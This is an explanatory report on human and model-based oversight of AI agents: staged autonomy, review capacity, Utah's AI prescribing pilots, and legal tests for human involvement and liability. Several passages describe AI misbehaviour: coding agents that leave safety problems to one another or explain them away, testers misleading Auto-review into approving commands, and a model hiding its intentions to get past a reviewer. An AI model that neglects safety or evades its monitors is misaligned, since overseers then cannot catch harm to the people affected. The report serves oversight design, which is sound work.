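If one model reviewer misses things, an organisation might add more reviewers or have its agents check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with teams of agents building a product together. In the main task, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

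Teams of agents produced programs that caught fewer sepsis cases than those from a single agent using the same model. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower on average with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with two other models, and one to five points lower with the two weakest. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Good results from a single agent therefore don't reliably predict how a team of the same agents will perform.

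The researchers call the main cause diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent looked after its own module, and often nobody ran the finished program on patient data to see whom it would send home. Agents that did notice a problem were more likely to leave it to someone else or explain it away. Testing the whole program, finding the harm and trying to fix it together statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, and for less of it on the recommender.

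Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

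Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building software, not approving payments. But the retailer could easily create the same gap if one agent checked that the order existed, another that the amount matched the price, and a third that the reply was polite, but none checked whether the customer had already received a replacement. One reviewer should have the whole case, the written policy and the power to stop the payment. If that reviewer is a model, a named employee must still be responsible for how well it works.

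When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction looks like a user request inside the second agent's task. Claude Code therefore has its classifier check the instruction before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. The classifier checks again when the work comes back, but any actions have already happened by then, so a flag only adds a warning to the report.

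### Fixed rules, model judgement and people

Both companies warn against relying on their model reviewers for the most serious actions. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex, "higher-risk actions should stop for review", although Auto-review can then approve some of those that cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to ever give firm guarantees. They add that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

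Anthropic recommends human review, although it found that people stop only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation and the finding are consistent if the person reviews a few important actions and has time to think. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. But people who think they review carefully may not, and the retailer can find out only by planting errors.

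A fixed rule is better than either reviewer for anything that can be written as an exact condition. It gives the same answer every time, no wording in an email can change that answer, and someone can test it completely before it goes live. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any attempt to publish the code. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear when the software condenses it, as Summer Yue believes happened to her instruction to wait. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

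Rules fail in a different way. They miss cases their author didn't think of, as the command filters did in the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. A limit at the payment provider is hard to get around, but it can't assess whether a customer's story is plausible or whether a reply gives away someone else's address, which a model reviewer can at least attempt.

For the retailer, this suggests the following division:

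- **Fixed rules** enforce the caps, match each refund to an order and keep the agent away from bank details.
- **A model reviewer** reads the refunds and replies that pass those rules, and holds any that don't fit the complaint or the policy.
- **A manager** decides on the largest refunds, on changes such as marking a shipment as lost, and on cases that the model reviewer holds.

Whether the manager can keep up depends on the model reviewer's false refusal rate. The agent proposes 200 refunds a day, of which 196 are correct. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured on coding work, the reviewer would wrongly hold about one a day. At the 28.1% rate Serdar and Mertayak found on workplace decisions, it would wrongly hold 55, more than the 40 the manager has time for. The retailer should first run the reviewer for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with those of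 someone who checks a sample thoroughly.

### Which reviewer is on by default

Many organisations never make this choice because their software comes with a default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March. The feature became available to all users on 10 July and the default on most plans in August. By late November, according to Anthropic, new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider for users with a recent version.

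However, users who had already chosen another mode keep it, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health data start in manual mode. Automated runs with no person present also start in manual mode, and the software denies any action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

OpenAI keeps a person as the default reviewer. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. In Cursor, Auto-review is the default for new users, according to Gomes and McPeak. Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026, and Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it keeps the same underlying agent software.

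Two programmers in the same company can therefore have different reviewers, because one installed an update or joined later. A company that wants a person to approve changes to its live systems should set the reviewer centrally, then try a harmless test change from an ordinary employee's machine to check whether the approval request goes to a person or a model.

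## Widen an agent's autonomy in stages and weigh the business gain

When a retailer first uses an agent to issue refunds, nobody knows how often it will refund the wrong person. After a thousand refunds, the retailer has a record to judge it by. If the record is good, the retailer can drop some checks, provided that the savings outweigh the added risk.

### How much autonomy organisations give their agents

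*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents for real users and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks, and it decides only how to carry out each part.

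Deploying agents to their own employees first probably protects teams more than keeping the step count low. Teams told the researchers that they do this because mistakes do less harm there and someone who knows the work is nearby. Of the surveyed agents, 52% mainly serve employees. One team's agent investigates outages with read-only access and writes bug reports, and engineers make the changes.

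The survey's sample is skewed towards the researchers' own professional networks. It also ended in October 2025, so controls on agents may have loosened since. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, based on the context of the calls. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

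The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement "in some way" is also a much looser condition than an approval gate. Even at 0.8%, a million calls would include about 8,000 irreversible actions. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve many file edits, each counted as a call. For an agent that mostly sends refunds and emails, the irreversible share would be far higher.

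Anthropic also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch and step in when needed.

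That is probably true of some of them, but only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stop. People who reach 750 sessions have also stayed with the product, while some who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have left. In more recent Anthropic data, on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, average use was 20 hours a week, so a new user can become experienced quickly.

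Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a refund agent that failed half the time would need more checking.

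In Claude Code, autonomy widens as people get used to the tool. An organisation can make it depend on the agent's error rate instead.

### Utah's three stages for a prescribing AI

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments based on patients' photos of their face and their answers to health questions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

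The system gains independence only within a narrow task. It handles mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only topical treatments, while clinicians decide on anything else. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal.

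Reviewing afterwards is reasonable here because if a doctor spots a poor choice of cream and contacts the patient after a few days' use, it has usually done little harm. It would be a bad way to check a drug whose first dose can be dangerous.

An earlier Utah pilot lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a check on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would give only one or two cases per drug, and reviewers would learn almost nothing about any one drug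 from a clean record. The retailer has the same reason to count lost parcels separately from damaged goods.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). One of their objections was that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who checks one renewal at a time could miss this, because each renewal may correctly match the one before. Some of the review therefore has to follow the same patients over time. Members of the licensing board did help develop the Nolla pilot, a state official told KSL.

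### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^100, which is just under 5% when p is 3%. The state could therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives this limit quickly.

| Clean cases in a row | Error rate is probably below | Chance that an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have appeared |
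|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

So 100 clean cases are good evidence that a system doesn't often get things wrong, but poor evidence about rare and severe errors. The first stage can't replace a limit such as Utah's restriction to skin treatments.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only a share q of them, the limit rises to about 3% divided by q. After 100 clean cases, the retailer can rule out an error rate above 3.5% if the reviewer catches 85% of errors, but only rates above about 22% if the reviewer catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The retailer therefore needs to know what share of its planted errors the reviewer caught before it can interpret a clean record.

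Later cases must also resemble the ones in the record. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Even with no errors, which he doesn't claim, those tests would support an error rate below 0.03% only for similar cases. Real patients may take blurred photos or leave out an allergy.

Requiring a perfect record can also reject a good agent. In the earlier example, the retailer's agent gets four of its 200 daily refunds wrong, or 2%. Reviewing an $80 refund pays for itself only when the error rate is about 3% or higher, so by the cost rule this agent doesn't need full review. Yet it has only a 13% chance of getting 100 refunds right in a row.

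The retailer should decide in advance how many cases to check and how many errors to accept. If it instead restarts the count after each error and waits for 100 correct refunds in a row, a worse agent would eventually pass through luck. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time reaches such a run after about 670 refunds on average, which takes less than four days at 200 a day.

### Stages for the retailer's refunds

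A version for refunds of around $80 might look like this:

| Stage | What people check | Before this stage starts | Before the next stage starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve first | Every refund, before payment | The payment code enforces the limits, and the agent has done well on past complaints | At most 4 of 100 refunds wrong, none seriously |
| Review afterwards | Every refund, during the overnight hold | The accounts team has cancelled a test refund in time | At most 21 of 1,000 refunds wrong, none seriously |
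| Sample | A random 10% after payment, plus suspicious cases | A daily limit on total refunds works, and a named person does the sampling | No further stage |

Before each stage, the retailer mostly tests its own checks, and it uses the error counts to test the agent. Four errors in 100 rule out a true error rate above about 9%. The retailer can accept that much uncertainty as long as the accounts team still reads every refund and can cancel it. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test 95% of the time.

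Finding no more than 21 errors in 1,000 refunds rules out an error rate above about 3%, the level below which full review costs more than it saves. The same agent, with a true error rate of 2%, would pass this test about two times in three. If it narrowly fails, the retailer should add the next 1,000 refunds to the count instead of starting again, for the reason just given. If managers catch only 85% of planted errors, the limit should drop from 21 errors to about 17.

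Before the count begins, the retailer has to define what counts as a serious error, such as paying someone other than the customer or revealing an address. A single serious error should keep the agent from moving to the next stage until someone has found the cause.

An agent's mistakes can also take time to surface. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents in insurance whose mistakes become visible only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. If customers usually complain about a wrong refund within a week, the retailer should wait at least that long before it treats a refund as correct.

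At three minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 50 hours. A manager who has two hours a day would need 25 working days, and the agent could handle only 40 refunds a day in the meantime. Rare actions may never produce enough evidence. If the agent asks to mark a shipment as lost twice a month, collecting 100 cases would take more than four years, so that action should keep its approval gate.

Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already do something much like the sampling stage. A model scores its confidence in each answer, experts receive the low-scoring answers, and the team also checks a random share of the high-scoring ones.

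### What the extra autonomy is worth

The retailer's direct saving from moving from full review to a 10% sample is small. The daily cost of review falls from $400 to $40, but the retailer loses about $320 to wrong refunds, so it saves only $40 a day. One mistake like the $24,000 shipment would cancel 600 days of savings. If the agent made only two wrong refunds a day, the saving would rise to $200. Dropping the approval step would also get customers their money sooner, which may be worth more than the reviewers' time.

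Most published figures on the gain come from programming. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive to begin with.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Developers who adopted AI tools early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, with records covering 802 developers.

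Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. He and colleagues can link an increase of about 46% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

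Even this better-controlled figure measures the effect of using AI tools at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping approvals. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and didn't cap spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

Finished software also increases less than the amount of code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Their coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

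They attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort, so a company can't easily make up for a shortage of testing or product decisions by generating more code.

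The same limit applies to refunds. Suppose an employee needs 12 minutes to settle a complaint by hand and three to check the agent's proposal. The same staff can then handle at most four times as many complaints, however fast the agent becomes. To go beyond that, the retailer has to leave some proposals unchecked or make each check quicker.

### From approving actions to reviewing results

Without approval prompts, people do more of their checking after the agent has finished. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a company whose agents work overnight without anyone approving each command. In the morning, people review the finished pull requests.

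At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% figure also holds for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

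Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems people used to catch, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little. But He and colleagues say their measures would miss code that is insecure or hard to maintain if nobody reverses it within weeks.

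The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. It reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific users account for it. For people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

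He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output. A company should set targets for how much human review to do and how thorough it should be, decide in advance which changes can skip it, and track the code that nobody reads any more. This tracking is easy to neglect because a count of merged pull requests doesn't show how many were reviewed. The retailer could report the number of refunds that nobody checked alongside the number it paid.

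### When to return to closer supervision

Checking a sample of cases is a slow way to detect a change. If an update makes an agent wrong 5% of the time, a weekly sample of 20 cases has a 64% chance of including at least one error in the first week, and that chance takes three weeks to reach 95%. When the retailer knows that something has changed, it should tighten supervision immediately instead of waiting for errors to appear in the sample.

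A new model version is the clearest case, because the old version produced the record of clean refunds. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break an agent's workflow, and that some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one. The retailer should stay on a fixed version if its supplier allows it, test the new one on past complaints, and then go back to reviewing every refund during the hold. It should repeat these checks when it rewrites the agent's instructions.

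When an agent gets a new tool, only the actions that tool makes possible need prior approval. The retailer also has to check whether the tool gives the agent another way to do something it could already do. If the agent can now issue vouchers, for example, a customer could receive a $50 refund and a $200 voucher for the same coat, and the refund cap would apply only to the refund.

After a serious error, the affected kind of action should return to prior approval until someone has found the cause and tested a fix. Software can make this switch automatically, as Claude Code does when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. While the accounts team reviews every refund, the retailer could set the trigger at ten wrong refunds in a day. If wrong refunds average four a day, the count would reach ten by chance only about once every four months.

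The agent's tasks can also change. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in areas such as urinary tract infections. The agent's record on acne would be weak evidence for any of these, and under the Utah agreement the company would need a signed amendment first. At the retailer, the agent's tasks may change without anyone deciding to change them. After Christmas, for example, many complaints come from people who received the order as a gift and never paid for it. The retailer should compare each week's mix of reasons, amounts and countries with the mix in its 1,000 tested refunds, and send unfamiliar kinds of refund back for approval.

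Closer supervision requires reviewers, and the retailer may have given them other work. If only one manager with two free hours is available, the agent should drop to 40 refunds a day until more reviewers are free. Employees should settle the other 160 by hand or tell those customers to expect a delay.

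## Meet the legal tests for human involvement and assign responsibility

Checking a random 10% of an agent's decisions may make financial sense and still fail a legal test, because some laws depend on whether a person took part in each decision. These laws cover decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or a job application, but not the deletion of a company database. Refusing an $80 refund will usually be too minor to count. However, the retailer might also have its agent assess customers who want to pay for large orders in instalments, and refusing credit is a standard example of a decision these laws cover.

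### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company might try to avoid this rule by having software produce only a score and leaving the decision to someone else.

The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, limited that tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

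Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly, to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision.

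The court wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the woman no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and whether an exception applied.

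Suppose the retailer's agent rates each instalment request from 1 to 100, and an employee then clicks to approve or refuse it. If the employee refuses 98 of every 100 customers with a low rating, the retailer's process looks much like the one in the SCHUFA case. That rate doesn't prove that the employee adds nothing, since a careful employee would often agree with an accurate rating. But the retailer would need to show what else the employee considered, and some cases where that information changed the outcome. The ruling doesn't say how rarely refusals must follow low scores for the use of a score to be safe. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a company should check the current text before relying on an exception.

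### What the person has to do

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". The act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires companies to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets a minister specify by regulation which cases count.

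The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has filled in the detail. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, expects the person to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
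- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria in every decision before it takes effect, so neither spot checks nor careful human design of the system is enough. If the retailer used the three stages suggested for refunds to handle instalment requests, only the first would clearly pass. Reviewing the day's batch during an overnight hold could pass if someone considers each request before the customer hears the result. Sampling would fail for the 90% of requests that nobody opened.

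Under the draft guide, if a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and software applies that choice, the business made the decision. The same would hold for a fixed rule that offers instalments only on orders above $200. The agent's conclusion that a particular customer looks unreliable would be different, because the agent evaluates personal information to reach it.

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026, include a comparable test. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing or employment, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result.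 Even a senior employee would fail this test if they saw only the agent's rating, because they would have no other information to analyse with it.

The laws differ more in what happens when the human step isn't real:

| | What the person must do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 22 gives no list | The decision is prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK | Take a meaningful part in each decision | The decision is usually allowed, with safeguards |
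| California | Interpret the output, weigh other information and have authority to change the result | The business must give notice and explain the decision on request, and usually let people opt out |

The British safeguards require the company to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's summary of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British retailer can therefore admit that its agent decides alone and provide the safeguards. That may protect customers better than having an employee click through a list, because a customer who complains would get a proper review.

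The five British criteria could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on the subject as forthcoming.

### Rejections nobody read

Requiring human review does not ensure that it happens. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment by the UK's ICO, found that most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their software only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that managers often ignored low-scoring candidates' answers, so in practice the software was rejecting those candidates.

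In the report's case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each. There may have been meaningful human involvement in the decisions about successful candidates.

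The average review time across all decisions can hide this. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is about two minutes. The retailer should look separately at review times for the customers its agent rates lowest, because a refusal hurts them and an employee is most tempted to skip their cases.

### What Article 14 will require, and when

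The EU AI Act sets requirements for the design of AI systems and for the people who use them. Its rule on human oversight, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only systems the act classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. An ordinary refund agent isn't on the list, but an agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness is.

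Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

*EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) also makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. A retailer that buys a system with a good approval screen doesn't meet this duty if it assigns approvals to whoever is available.

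The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because approvers can share a misunderstanding, as Citibank's three did when they passed the payment. But the article doesn't require the two people to work from different evidence, so both could make the same mistake about a blurred photo.

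These rules do not apply yet. The amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption could matter a lot for agents because their underlying models change often, and a company relying on it would have to know whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, can help companies prepare, but it refers to the text of June 2024, so they should take the dates from the amended act.

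Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still suffer from it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that, and results from tests with planted errors would be better evidence than a training certificate.

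The article also may not fit agents well. Valente (2026) argues in *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission forum, that it assumes a person reviews a recommendation before acting, whereas an agent acts first and the person reviews afterwards, if at all. This is only partly right, since a stop button is meant for a system that is already acting. But stopping a refund agent doesn't reverse the last payment, and the article doesn't specify which actions must wait for approval.

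Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations on limiting an agent's risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and helping end users take responsibility. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks that the oversight still works. Following it is no defence against a claim under EU or UK law, but a retailer could use it as a checklist for the many agents that Article 14 doesn't cover.

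### An approval click doesn't settle who is at fault

Passing a legal test for human involvement doesn't decide who pays when something goes wrong. An approval record shows only that an employee clicked to approve. The customer's claim is normally against the company, which may in turn have a claim against its software supplier. Whether the employee did anything wrong is a separate question.

A Canadian case shows why responsibility usually falls first on the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), passenger Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said they couldn't. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the chatbot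 was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason Moffatt should have known to trust one page over another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave advice, and no employee had approved its answer. But approval would hardly have helped Air Canada, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work.

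The ICO takes a similar position on personal data. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the regulator warned companies they remain responsible for protecting that data even when AI acts autonomously. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance." It can be harder to establish which company is responsible when several run parts of one agent. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists this among the six themes on which the ICO has asked for evidence.

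The software's manufacturer can also be liable. The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover a company's deleted database or purely financial losses, such as a wrong refund.

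Suppose an agent on a home computer asks to "clean up duplicates", the owner approves, and the agent deletes the family's photos. The manufacturer can argue that the owner was careless, and a court may reduce the compensation for that reason. The owner can reply that the prompt didn't show which files would disappear. Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and manufacturers now have plenty of evidence that users approve dangerous requests. A product that is safe only if people read every prompt closely might therefore count as defective. If a third party, such as a repair shop, had approved the deletion, its mistake wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner. It is not yet clear how courts will treat approval prompts under the directive.

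Contracts often place responsibility on the user instead. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. A term like this can affect how a retailer and its supplier divide a loss, but it doesn't bind the retailer's customers, who never agreed to it. Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

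Mitchell and colleagues point out that guidelines and product messages tell users to check for mistakes, but the tools for doing so are "virtually absent". Before accepting a duty to review, the retailer should check that the product makes review possible. It could ask the supplier for the exact arguments of every tool call, a log it can keep, and notice before the model changes. If the supplier refuses, the retailer is taking responsibility for errors it cannot see.

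### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person who gave the final approval can take the blame for a failure, even though they had little control over the technical system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. A manager who approves "Refund $80, parcel lost" relies on a similar signal, because the screen shows what the agent reported instead of where the parcel is. Amazon's description of its December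 2025 outage as "user error" somewhat resembles the early blame placed on the plant's operators.

Elish's argument implies that investigators should establish what the manager could see and do before they assign blame. A manager who had the courier's record open and ignored it still made a mistake.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then cause harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. For example, an agency can answer criticism of an unreliable risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official almost always follows the score.

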